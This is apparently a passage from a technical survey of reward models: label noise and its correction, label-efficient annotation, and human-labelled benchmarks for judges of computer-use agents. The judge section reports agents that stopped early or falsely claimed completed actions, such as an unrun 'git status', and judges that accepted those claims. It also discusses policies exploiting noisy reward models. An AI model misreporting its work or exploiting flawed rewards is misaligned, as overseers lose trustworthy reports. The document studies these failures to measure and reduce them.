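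With best-of-12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over single models when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The larger gain suggests that noise makes a single reward model easier to exploit. Averaging the five scores did not prevent over-optimization under noise, but the two cautious methods did. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. All five models learn from the same labels, however, so an ensemble gives little protection against consistent errors in those labels.

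Label noise can make the policy worse without lowering the reward model's accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap. Suppose the KL penalty coefficient τ is 0.5 and two drafts start out equally likely. With a reward gap of 1, the optimal policy produces the better draft 88% of the time. Flipping 25% of the labels reduces the gap to 0.47 and that rate to 72%, though pairwise accuracy on these drafts is still perfect. A developer could undo this loss by lowering τ.

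Smaller gaps between scores can't be the whole explanation, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores and label noise hurts there too. A likely second cause is that flipped labels shrink the score differences that reflect real quality, but not the accidental errors a reward model picks up from limited data. The top score among 12,500 candidates is then more likely to result from such an error. This effect would barely show up in a test on typical pairs.

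Accuracy also counts every pair equally, however much is at stake in it. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added labels marking which of two preferences was stronger. Choosing those pairs so that weak and strong preferences were equally represented produced the most accurate model, about 8 points ahead of the nearest baseline, while giving more weight to strong preferences produced a less accurate model that wrote better answers. The strength labels came from AI scores and the main comparison used no flipped labels, but the result is direct evidence that training a model to get more close calls right can make it worse at the comparisons that matter most.

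### Errors that depend on the example

Annotators make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the error rate as ρ(x), which can differ for every example x. Their reward model scores one output at a time, and its expected training loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = average over x of [(1 − ρ(x)) × loss on the true label + ρ(x) × loss on a wrong label]

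A model that fits the data well learns the more likely label for each example, so it learns the wrong answer where ρ(x), the probability that the label is wrong, is above one half. The average error rate can therefore be misleading. If 20% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the correct label is still more likely for every example. But if the same errors all fall on one type of example and make up most of its labels, the model learns the wrong answers for that type.

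This also explains why Gao, Alon and Metzler found that three kinds of label noise did similar harm when the overall error rate was the same. One was purely random, and the other two concentrated errors on pairs with similar scores. None of them made the wrong label more likely than the right one.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the more dangerous case, in which whole types of comparison have reversed labels. They scored each comparison on features such as the answers' lengths and flipped the label of every comparison that scored above a threshold. The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary DPO on HH_Golden, a dataset with large differences between preferred and rejected answers. The third column shows the accuracy to expect if the model learned the flipped types exactly backwards and everything else as well as it did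 without flipped labels.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Accuracy if flipped types are reversed | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 26.9% |

Accuracy stays within about 4 points of the third column, so the model seems to have learned most of the reversed pattern. More alarmingly, with 10% of labels flipped, an LLM judge preferred the starting model's answers about two thirds of the time, even though accuracy was still 93.5%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this problem.

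The win rate can also rise while accuracy falls. On UltraFeedback, flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 61.8% and the win rate from 67% to 56%. With 40% flipped, accuracy fell further to 51.9%, but the win rate recovered to 64%. Xu and colleagues don't explain the recovery. Flips that depend on length may change how long the policy's answers are, and the judge may prefer answers of a certain length.

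### Estimates of the error rate in real datasets

To estimate how many real labels are wrong, Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with a model's predictions and flags the ones that look wrong:

| Dataset | Labels flagged |
|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Bai's dataset) | 39.0% |
| SHP | 47.8% |

A flagged label is one that a model rates as unlikely, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. The model may be wrong, or the annotator may have an unusual but stable preference.

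The two highest figures can't be random flip rates. If 39% of Bai's labels were random flips, no model could correctly predict more than 61% of held-out labels, but Bai and colleagues' reward models predicted about 72% of those in the helpfulness data. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite a reward model that disagreed with only 26.3% of SHP's labels, which would be impossible if 47.8% of them were random flips.

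The method probably inflates these two figures. Pan's count for HH-RLHF is 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, which suggests that the tool evaluated each reply separately. But the annotators only chose the better reply in each pair. If both replies were bad, the better one would still carry a positive label and look like an error, even though the annotator chose correctly. HelpSteer doesn't have this problem because its annotators gave each reply its own score.

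### Dropping suspect labels

Pan's method, SelectiveRM, tries to ignore wrong labels during training. It relies on optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match one collection of items with another. Here it matches labelled examples with the reward model's own predictions. The cost of matching example i with the prediction for example j is

distance between the texts of i and j + mismatch between the label of i and the prediction for j

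A frozen language model turns each text into a list of numbers, which the method uses to compute the distance between texts. An example matches well if its label resembles the predictions for similar texts. If the label contradicts those predictions, every possible match is poor, because either the texts are far apart or the label and the prediction disagree.

Ordinary optimal transport would match every example, but SelectiveRM matches only a share κ and gives the rest no weight in that training step. The developer sets κ to one minus the estimated error rate, so with an estimate of 20%, SelectiveRM leaves out the fifth of the examples that match worst. It then updates the model on the matched examples, makes new predictions and repeats the matching, so a label dropped at one step can return later.

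Pan and colleagues converted the scores in three datasets to positive and negative labels and flipped 20% of them. SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error on clean test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on SafeRLHF. It had the lowest error of all the methods tested, but the best competing method came close, with 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Most of the benefit comes from dropping labels, since doing so without considering the distance between texts gave nearly the same results as the full method.

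The experiment tests SelectiveRM under easier conditions than the theory requires. The chance that a label was flipped depended only on whether it was positive or negative, not on the example's content, so the experiment doesn't show that SelectiveRM can handle errors concentrated on one type of output. The reward model was also a small network on top of frozen features, which has less capacity to memorize wrong labels than a fully trained language model.

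The gains for trained policies were small. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered HarmBench's 2,000 harmful prompts. An LLM judge rated 74.5% of its answers as safe, compared with 72.7% for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. The margin of error on this 1.8-point difference is about 2.8 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. The largest gain was on FFT, a test of toxic requests, where the share of safe answers rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

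### Modelling the flips, or demanding more evidence

A developer can also correct for errors without dropping any labels. If the flip rate is ρ for every comparison, Chowdhury and colleagues replace the usual loss with

[(1 − ρ) × loss on the given label − ρ × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2ρ)

For a score gap of 1, the usual loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one. With a flip rate of ρ = 0.25, the corrected losses are −0.19 and 1.81. Their average, weighted by three quarters for correct labels and one quarter for flipped ones, is 0.31, the same loss a clean label would have produced. The correction removes the bias on average, but it exaggerates the effect of each label, so the developer still needs more labels than if they were all clean.

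A single rate can't describe errors that depend on the example. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate flip probability ε for each comparison, from the lengths of the answers, how predictable they are to the model, and the gap between their scores. If p is the chance that a person truly prefers the labelled winner, the chance of seeing that label is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Training alternates between improving the estimate of ε and improving the policy. Labels with ε near one half have almost no effect. When ε is above one half, the method trains on the opposite of the label.

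With 40% of HH_Golden's labels flipped, this method had 98.8% accuracy and a 78.6% win rate, compared with 58.6% and 26.9% for ordinary DPO. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, its accuracy was 70.8%, while Chowdhury's single-rate correction had 47.7%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The test favoured the method, however, because a logistic formula on features of the answers produced the flips, and the method also estimates flips with a logistic formula. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by letting the estimator use only length, but real annotators may not follow such a formula. On UltraFeedback's original labels, the method raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% without improving the win rate.

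If most labels favour long answers, people may like long answers or may often misjudge them, and it's impossible to tell which from the labels alone. The method relies on the policy learning the correct pattern first, during a warm-up period. Without the warm-up, accuracy on HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped was 77% to 85%, instead of 97% to 99%.

Duan and colleagues train a Bayesian reward model without trying to identify wrong labels. The model computes the score as a sum of factors, each multiplied by a weight that is the same for all outputs. The factors and weights are non-negative, and each is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Training penalizes moving these distributions away from a starting assumption that favours small values, so a factor that helps explain only a few stray labels will probably end up with a weight near zero.

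With Gemma 2B and 40,000 comparisons, the Bayesian model's accuracy was 74.2% without added noise, against 68.8% for the ordinary model. With 25% label noise, the Bayesian model fell 2.4 points to 71.8% and the ordinary one fell 2.8 points to 66.0%. On this test, then, the Bayesian model was more accurate overall but only slightly more resistant to noise. On RewardBench, the evidence for noise resistance was mixed. Adding noise increased the Bayesian model's lead from 4.0 to 13.1 points for Gemma 2 2B, but reduced it from 8.0 to 6.5 for the older Gemma 2B.

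The Bayesian approach may help with a systematic error that nobody has identified in advance. On a set of hard comparisons in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted, it reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12. This was evidently not enough for the model to identify the better answer, since its accuracy on those comparisons rose by only 2.7 points, from 33.6% to about 36%, still worse than guessing.

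### What a noise filter may delete

All these methods need some way to distinguish a wrong label from an unusual one. SelectiveRM checks whether the label agrees with those on similar examples. Suppose again that 60% of annotators want the client email to keep the oncology appointment private and 40% want it to give the reason. The minority's labels are hard to match because they contradict most labels on similar emails. If the developer's tool flags them as errors and sets κ to 0.6, the reward model may learn from the majority alone and treat a 60/40 split as near-unanimous. If Xu's method estimates that a minority label is more likely wrong than right, it goes further and trains on the opposite preference.

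SelectiveRM may also discard correct labels on hard cases. Its proof assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores, but the two drafts of the email differ by only one clause, and that clause decides whether the agent has disclosed a medical appointment. A careful annotator who notices it may give a label that clashes with those on nearly identical emails. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested a filter that keeps only pairs with a large gap in gold scores. It improved the policy when errors were concentrated on close calls, even after removing more than half the data, but not when labels were flipped at random. The strictest filtering did harm. The filter also relied on the gold reward model's scores, which no real developer has.

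Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs correct labels to agree with the labels of similar examples more than wrong labels do, and that errors with a consistent pattern could make it fail. They don't address annotators who disagree because they hold different values.

Flipping experiments can't show whether a filter removes careless errors or sincere minority views, because they count the original labels as correct and every added flip as an error. The filter can't distinguish the two either. To find out which it removes, researchers would have to show the dropped comparisons to the same annotators again and see how many stand by their choice.

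## Ways of getting more from few human labels

### Repeated labels or more pairs

Instead of filtering out wrong labels later, a developer can ask several people about each comparison and keep the majority verdict. If three annotators are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

Three labels are worth more on three different pairs than on the same pair. By the rule in the previous section, a label with flip rate ρ is worth about (1 − 2ρ)² clean labels. At a flip rate of 25%, each label is worth 0.25 clean labels, so three labels on different pairs are worth 0.75. The majority vote of three labels on one pair has a flip rate of about 16%, so it is worth only 0.47.

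In this simple count, labeling three pairs once each is better than labeling one pair three times at any accuracy between 50% and 100%. With annotators who are right 75% of the time, 56% of the votes split two to one. A two-to-one majority is also right only 75% of the time, because two opposing labels cancel out and leave only one. However, the count leaves out the work of producing the outputs. Three pairs need six outputs instead of two, which matters if each output is a long agent run.

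Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, compared the two policies in a simulation using three dialogue datasets in which three people had labelled the emotion in each line. They hid some labels and used the rest to predict how the annotators would label the next line. One policy spread the visible labels evenly, while the other showed all three labels for some lines and none for the rest. Spreading the labels gave better predictions in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

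In a separate test, they predicted one annotator's label from the other annotators' labels for the same line. Adding a second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as adding the first. They also tried predicting which lines would benefit most from extra labels. This worked better than spreading labels evenly on two datasets but worse on the third. All of this is only indirect evidence about reward models, because the labels describe emotions, not preferences.

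Validation sets need the opposite choice, because random errors don't average out of a measured accuracy. Suppose a reward model picks the truly better output 90% of the time. Tested against labels that are 75% accurate, it will agree with

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%

of them, however many there are. Against the majority of three annotators, the figure is 77.5%. More annotators per pair would bring it closer to 90%, while more pairs would only measure the wrong figure more precisely. A developer who knew the annotators' error rate could correct for it, but estimating that rate also takes repeated or expert labels. Single labels may still be enough to find out which of two reward models is better, if the annotators' mistakes don't favour either.

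### Choosing which pairs to label

In active learning, the developer uses the current model to choose the pairs it should learn the most from. Researchers disagree about which pairs those are. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends choosing pairs that the reward model scores nearly equally and spending more of the budget in early rounds. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and reports results at least as good as those of fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

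Nearly equal scores can mean that two outputs are equally good, or that the model doesn't know which is better. Suppose two reward models both fit the labels collected so far. For one pair of drafts, both models give draft A a 50% chance of winning. For another pair, one model gives A 90% and the other gives it 10%. The average prediction is 50% each time, but only a label on the second pair would show which model is right. A selection rule called information gain captures this difference:

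information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the second. A rule that selects pairs only for their close scores would treat the two alike, and would send annotators many near-ties, where their labels are close to coin tosses. The 2024 study used a simulated annotator and assumed every pair was equally costly to label, so it may understate this problem.

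*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested rules for choosing which comparisons to label on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and steering through mazes, with 60 labels per task. Each rule was combined with five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that matched or beat random selection with all five. Most of the labels were synthetic. With labels from crowdworkers, none of the five methods predicted preferences well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the workers.

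*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a selection rule with a mathematical guarantee on the number of labels it needs, which depends on how hard the problem is. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that active selection has little or no benefit over random selection in online DPO, where the policy keeps producing new outputs for comparison. It suggests this is because these outputs already provide a rich choice of pairs and modern language models have learned much of what they need before this stage. The experiments covered one selection strategy and models with up to 7 billion parameters, so they don't rule out gains elsewhere. Still, a developer should test active selection against random selection before budgeting for a sixfold saving.

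### Picking the best of several outputs

An annotator can also pick the best of N outputs for the same prompt. The developer then pairs the winner with either the worst output or a random one of the rest. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what a reward model learns from such pairs.

Let F(a) be the share of the model's outputs that are no better than a. For a to win, the other N − 1 outputs must all be worse, so the chance of a winning grows with F(a) to the power N − 1. In the simplest version of the analysis, the rejected output is a separate random draw. If there are many possible outputs and none is common, the reward model then learns a gap between a and b of

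(N − 1) × log(F(a) / F(b))

The gap between an output at the 80th percentile and one at the 40th is 0.69 with N = 2 and 10.4 with N = 16. A reward model trained on few labels makes large estimation errors, but these are less likely to reverse the order of two outputs if the gap between them is large.

The drawback of a large N is poor coverage of ordinary outputs. A comparison involves two outputs from the worse half only when all N outputs come from that half, which happens a quarter of the time with N = 2 but only once in 65,536 times with N = 16. With a large N, the reward model therefore gets almost no direct evidence about how to rank mediocre outputs. For this reason, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful.

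In the synthetic experiment, N = 2 was at least as accurate as larger values once there were 8,192 or more comparisons. At 131,072 comparisons, it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. Another experiment used real prompts from UltraFeedback and answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In that experiment, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, and the smaller N was never more accurate.

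The apparent fourfold saving in labels does not carry over to human annotators, because a reward model chose among the outputs in that experiment. A human would have to read 32,768 outputs with N = 16 and only 16,384 with N = 2. Finding the best of 16 outputs in a tournament takes 15 pairwise comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one output, and that makes 30,720 for the whole dataset. Pukdee and colleagues write that a tournament needs log₂ N comparisons, which would be four for 16 outputs, but log₂ N is the number of rounds.

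A large N is therefore worthwhile only if choosing the best of 16 takes less than four times as long as choosing the better of two. This is plausible for images, which people can see at a glance, but unlikely for agent trajectories, because annotators spend most of their time reading them.

The developer can also change which outputs the annotator sees. On SafeRLHF, with N = 4, adding more low-scoring answers to the candidates raised the reward model's accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. The task was to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, and mediocre answers fall between the two.

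### Human labels that control machine labels

Simply mixing human and synthetic examples did not beat the better of the two alone in the budget experiment described earlier. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human labels instead help decide which machine-labelled pairs enter the training set. The company Skywork AI began with 40 million public comparisons of uneven quality, more than 99% of which contain machine-written text. The procedure has four steps:

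1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, how controversial the choice is and what a good answer needs. Trained annotators then check a small share of the pairs. They must look up facts with a search engine and may consult language models, but they make the final decision. Their labels form the gold set.
2. The developers train a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and test it on the gold set. For each gold pair it gets wrong, they retrieve the eight most similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it gets right with probability p, they retrieve 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a confident correct answer brings in only one.
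3. Several language models label the retrieved pairs repeatedly, and the developers combine the verdicts. Each prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels as examples.
4. After eight rounds of this, the developers have about a million pairs, and human labelling stops. They train another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. A pair from the rest of the pool stays in the dataset if its original label agrees with this model and also with either the best earlier reward model or the language-model judges.

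The result was 26 million pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives no exact number of human labels. It reports fewer than 500,000 fully checked pairs, but also 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months, which comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000. Even the lower estimate is larger than Stiennon's summarization dataset, so the human-labeled set is small only relative to the 26 million pairs. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

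To separate the effects of scale, filtering and human input, the developers trained reward models on an early version of the data. The table shows average benchmark scores after the eight rounds. In two of the conditions, they also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and put these pairs back:

| Treatment of the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 72.2 |
| Filtering by machines alone | 74.2 |
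| Filtering by machines alone, plus reversed pairs | 74.5 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting dataset did not produce a better model. But about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

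Human guidance raised the score by 4.8 points without the reversed pairs and by 8.5 points with them. These gains combine the direct value of the human labels with their influence on the machine labels, because the human-guided training sets also contain the human-checked pairs. In a single-round experiment that roughly separates the two effects, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and showing the models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9. Direct human checking raised the score by 2.3 points.

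Much of the human contribution depended on tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the score by 0.4 points. With the machine-written descriptions, the gain was 1.1 points, and with search engines and language models as well, it was 3.2. The groups of pairs differed, which alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided annotators may be due to chance.

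The finished reward model also helped in reinforcement learning. Llama policies trained with it averaged 40.9 on four chatbot benchmarks, while those trained with the best older Skywork model tested averaged 34.4. For Qwen policies, the averages were 52.3 and 49.0.

### Synthetic pairs without any text

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents LENS, a method for expanding a small preference dataset without writing new answers. LENS works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding into 16 numbers, to rebuild the embedding from them, and to keep preferred and rejected answers apart.

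LENS then adds small random changes to the 16 numbers and rebuilds an embedding from the result. This gives a plausible embedding for an answer that nobody has written, with the same label as the original. The reward model, another small network, trains on the real and synthetic embeddings together.

Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs from Bai's dataset and, separately, 1,000 from Stiennon's. To test each reward model, they used it to choose the best of 16 answers and scored the chosen answers with a much stronger reward model:

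| Training data | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human-labelled pairs | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Eightfold expansion with newly written text (best method) | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Eightfold expansion with LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |

Producing the synthetic embeddings took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for the text. Even with only 100 human pairs, using the method to expand the set fourfold raised the score on conversations from 0.68 to 0.93.

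The synthetic pairs contain no new human judgments. They probably help by training the reward model to also give high scores to answers close to a preferred one, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. The score depends on the variance of the random changes. With a fourfold expansion, it was 1.96 at the best variance, 1.63 at a tenth of that variance and 1.51 at a hundred times that variance.

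Tao and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

true gap of synthetic pair ≥ true gap of original pair − error from added noise − error from rebuilding

If the original label is correct and one email is much better than the other, the synthetic pair is therefore also in the right order. This is less certain when the two emails are almost equally good. If the annotator clicked on the wrong email, small changes will mostly leave the copies in the wrong order too, so an eightfold expansion can turn one mistake into about eight. A noise filter that compares each label with those on similar examples might then miss the mistake, because the copies have the same wrong label.

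The ablations in the main paper vary the amount of noise and the number of original pairs, but not the share of wrong labels. Since Bai's labels contain many errors, the gains suggest that LENS tolerates ordinary random mistakes, but they don't show what happens when annotators consistently make the same mistake. The scores also come from a reward model, not from people. In a further test, GPT-4 compared two language models trained on answers selected by the reward models, and in 61% of comparisons it preferred the one that used LENS.

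### How errors and gaps in the human core spread

Skywork's developers had annotators review random samples of their automatic filter's decisions. The annotators agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering together, the figures were 71% and 60%, so human guidance clearly improved the filter. Still, if the 86% holds for the whole dataset, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels.

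Random errors at that rate would matter much less than errors concentrated on one type of output, but the developers report only overall agreement, which can't distinguish the two. The reviewers may also share the annotators' assumptions. For each pair, annotators followed written guidelines that language models had drafted. They gave priority to objective and uncontroversial cases and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The developers acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

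Best-of-N labelling can amplify the effect of an annotator's bias. An annotator who favours long answers is more likely to find a very long one among 16 candidates than among two. Pukdee's experiments couldn't detect this because the same reward model chose the winners and defined which answers were better.

Gaps in the labels are harder to detect than errors. Skywork's retrieval step looks for pairs similar to the gold pairs, especially the gold pairs that the reward model gets wrong. If no gold pair involves an agent disclosing a medical appointment, testing on the gold pairs can't reveal that the reward model misjudges such disclosures, and the retrieval step won't target more examples of them. Active learning that selects pairs by the reward model's uncertainty can also miss these cases, because the model may be confidently wrong about them.

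A partial remedy is to set aside some of the labeling budget for pairs chosen at random. If 2% of the agent's outputs disclose something they shouldn't, a random sample of 150 outputs has about a 95% chance of including at least one such output, though annotators still have to recognize the disclosure.

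## Human-labelled tests of the models that judge agents

A developer who plans to train an agent on a judge model's verdicts needs to know how often they are right. The usual test compares them with human labels that are treated as correct. Trajectories take a long time to label, so these test sets contain only hundreds of trajectories, or a little over a thousand, while chatbot datasets often contain tens of thousands of comparisons.

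### What 800 hours of labelling produced

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents. These agents operate websites, phones and desktop programs by looking at screenshots and then clicking, typing or running commands. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks, and other annotators removed the ambiguous or impossible ones, leaving about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted these tasks in runs of up to 100 steps. An automatic filter removed runs spoiled by network failures or anti-bot checks, which left 1,128.

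Six graduate students in computer science labelled the trajectories. Three students independently read each trajectory in full, chose success or failure, and wrote down their reasons. Under a deliberately strict rule, a run counted as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without finding or checking it in the environment. All three readers agreed on 75% of the trajectories. Two senior reviewers discussed the other 282 and agreed on a label for each. They also discarded 109 trajectories with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

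The labelling and reviews took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 trajectories in the final set. Pairs of students agreed 83.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797, which is higher than the ordinary formula allows. That formula divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. The students disagreed 16.7% of the time, and chance disagreement between success and failure labels is at most 50%, so alpha can be at most about 0.67.

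The splits also give a rough estimate of a single student's reliability. If the senior reviewers always sided with the majority, students were right in all of the unanimous cases and two thirds of the others, or about 92% of the time.

### Ordinary and hard trajectories

Each judge received the task, the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning, and the last five screenshots. The table shows six of the models, including a reward model that Sun and colleagues trained themselves, OS-Shepherd-9B:

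| Judge | Accuracy, full set | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard set | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 95.7% | 81.8% | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 77.3% |
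| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

The best judge, at 89.7%, was about as reliable as a single student and just below the 90% that Sun and colleagues describe as a common working minimum for training.

To build the hard set, reviewers re-examined 373 trajectories, most of which the students had disagreed on. They kept 284 and returned the rest to the full set, either because the disagreement hadn't come from real difficulty or to keep the planned mix of platforms and outcomes. They also found that 18 of the 373 labels, nearly 5%, were still wrong after the earlier checks.

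About 70% of the hard trajectories are failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would score 69.7%, the same as the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught, avoids this problem. On that measure, the program would get 50%, while Claude Opus 4.8 still gets 69.7%. The 27 judges had an average accuracy of 52% on the hard set.

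The full set includes the hard set, where Claude Opus 4.8 made 86 of its roughly 105 errors. It was right on 97% of the other 735 trajectories. Disagreement between careful annotators is therefore a useful warning that a judge may also get the case wrong. The hard-set score doesn't estimate accuracy in everyday use, because the reviewers chose these trajectories for their difficulty.

### Why judges accept failed runs

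Taken together, the 27 judges wrongly accepted about three failed runs for every successful run they wrongly rejected. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Every judge's most common error was accepting a run in which the agent had stopped before finishing the task. These errors made up two thirds of the total. One task required the agent to run `git status`. The command never appeared in the terminal, but several judges accepted the agent's account of its work.

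Sun and colleagues think judges rely too much on what the agent writes about itself. When they tested this by removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning, the judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Showing the judges different screenshots changed their accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of verdicts.

This experiment shows that judges depend on the text, but it's weaker evidence that false claims in the text mislead them. When the researchers removed only the agent's reasoning and kept the list of actions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, so the record of the agent's actions provides much of the text's value. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing message, from reporting success to reporting failure, and count how many verdicts changed. The judges' instructions already warned that the history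 might contain false claims of success, so a general warning is evidently not enough.

Sometimes the input doesn't contain the evidence a judge needs. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that correctly compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes. None of the screenshots showed the file's size, so the judge could not confirm the result.

Training can make a judge less lenient. OS-Shepherd-9B was trained on 96,600 samples for which several strong judges gave the same verdict, with no new human labels. Training raised the share of failures it caught from 59.9% to 86.0%, but lowered the share of successes it accepted from 98.9% to 86.6%. Judging the full set cost $1.36, compared with $86 for Claude Opus 4.8. Because its training labels came from other judges, it may have learned errors they share, which only the human-labelled test can reveal.

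### Why re-running and voting help little

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge on the same trajectories at a temperature of 0.7, between 6% and 9% of its verdicts changed. Its overall accuracy stayed about the same because the new errors and the new correct answers roughly cancelled out. The individual verdicts that an agent learns from can therefore be fairly random even when the benchmark score is stable.

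A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right 97% of the time, but these judges tend to fail on the same trajectories. Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of trajectories, and conclude that the difficulty lies in knowing which judge to trust. The 99% figure is less informative than it seems, because with only two possible verdicts, a pool with one judge that always returns "success" and one that always returns "failure" will contain the right answer every time.

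Lin and colleagues found a similarly small gain from voting on their own 272 trajectories. Their best single judge was right 82.0% of the time, and a majority vote of three judge runs was right 83.1% of the time. When they accepted a verdict only if all three runs agreed, 89.8% of the success verdicts and 93.3% of the failure verdicts were right, but about 35% of trajectories got no verdict. Requiring agreement is useful when trajectories are easy to collect and the developer can discard some. However, the discarded ones are probably the hardest, so an agent trained only on the rest would get little feedback where the judges are least reliable. These figures may be slightly optimistic because Lin and colleagues compared combinations of judges on the same trajectories they used to report the result.

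### Separate labels for process and outcome

An agent may find the right product but be unable to check out because the website requires a password it doesn't have. A single success label would then either penalize the agent for something beyond its control or reward a run that left the user without the product.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore give each trajectory two labels. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process label records how well the agent carried out the task, leaving aside obstacles it couldn't control. It comes from a rubric:

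process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

In one task, an agent had to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight between Singapore and Langkawi, or report that there were no such flights. It earned 2 out of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 out of 7 for checking whether direct flights existed, and 1 out of 4 for the price. Its total was 10/13, or 0.77, just below the 0.8 needed to count as a process success. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would not have applied, and the same work would have earned 9/9.

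The researchers released CUAVerifierBench, a test set with both kinds of label for 246 runs by a small web agent called Fara-7B. Their own experts labelled 140 of the runs, and at least two annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled each of the other 106.

They also built a judge, the Universal Verifier, which first writes a rubric from the task alone, because a model call that both writes and applies the rubric tends to choose criteria that fit whatever the agent did. The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and compares them with the agent's claims. A separate step checks for side effects, such as the agent adding a product to the shopping cart when the user had only asked about delivery times. Judging a run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

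The table compares its outcome verdicts with those of two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. A false positive is a failed run that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a successful run that it rejects.

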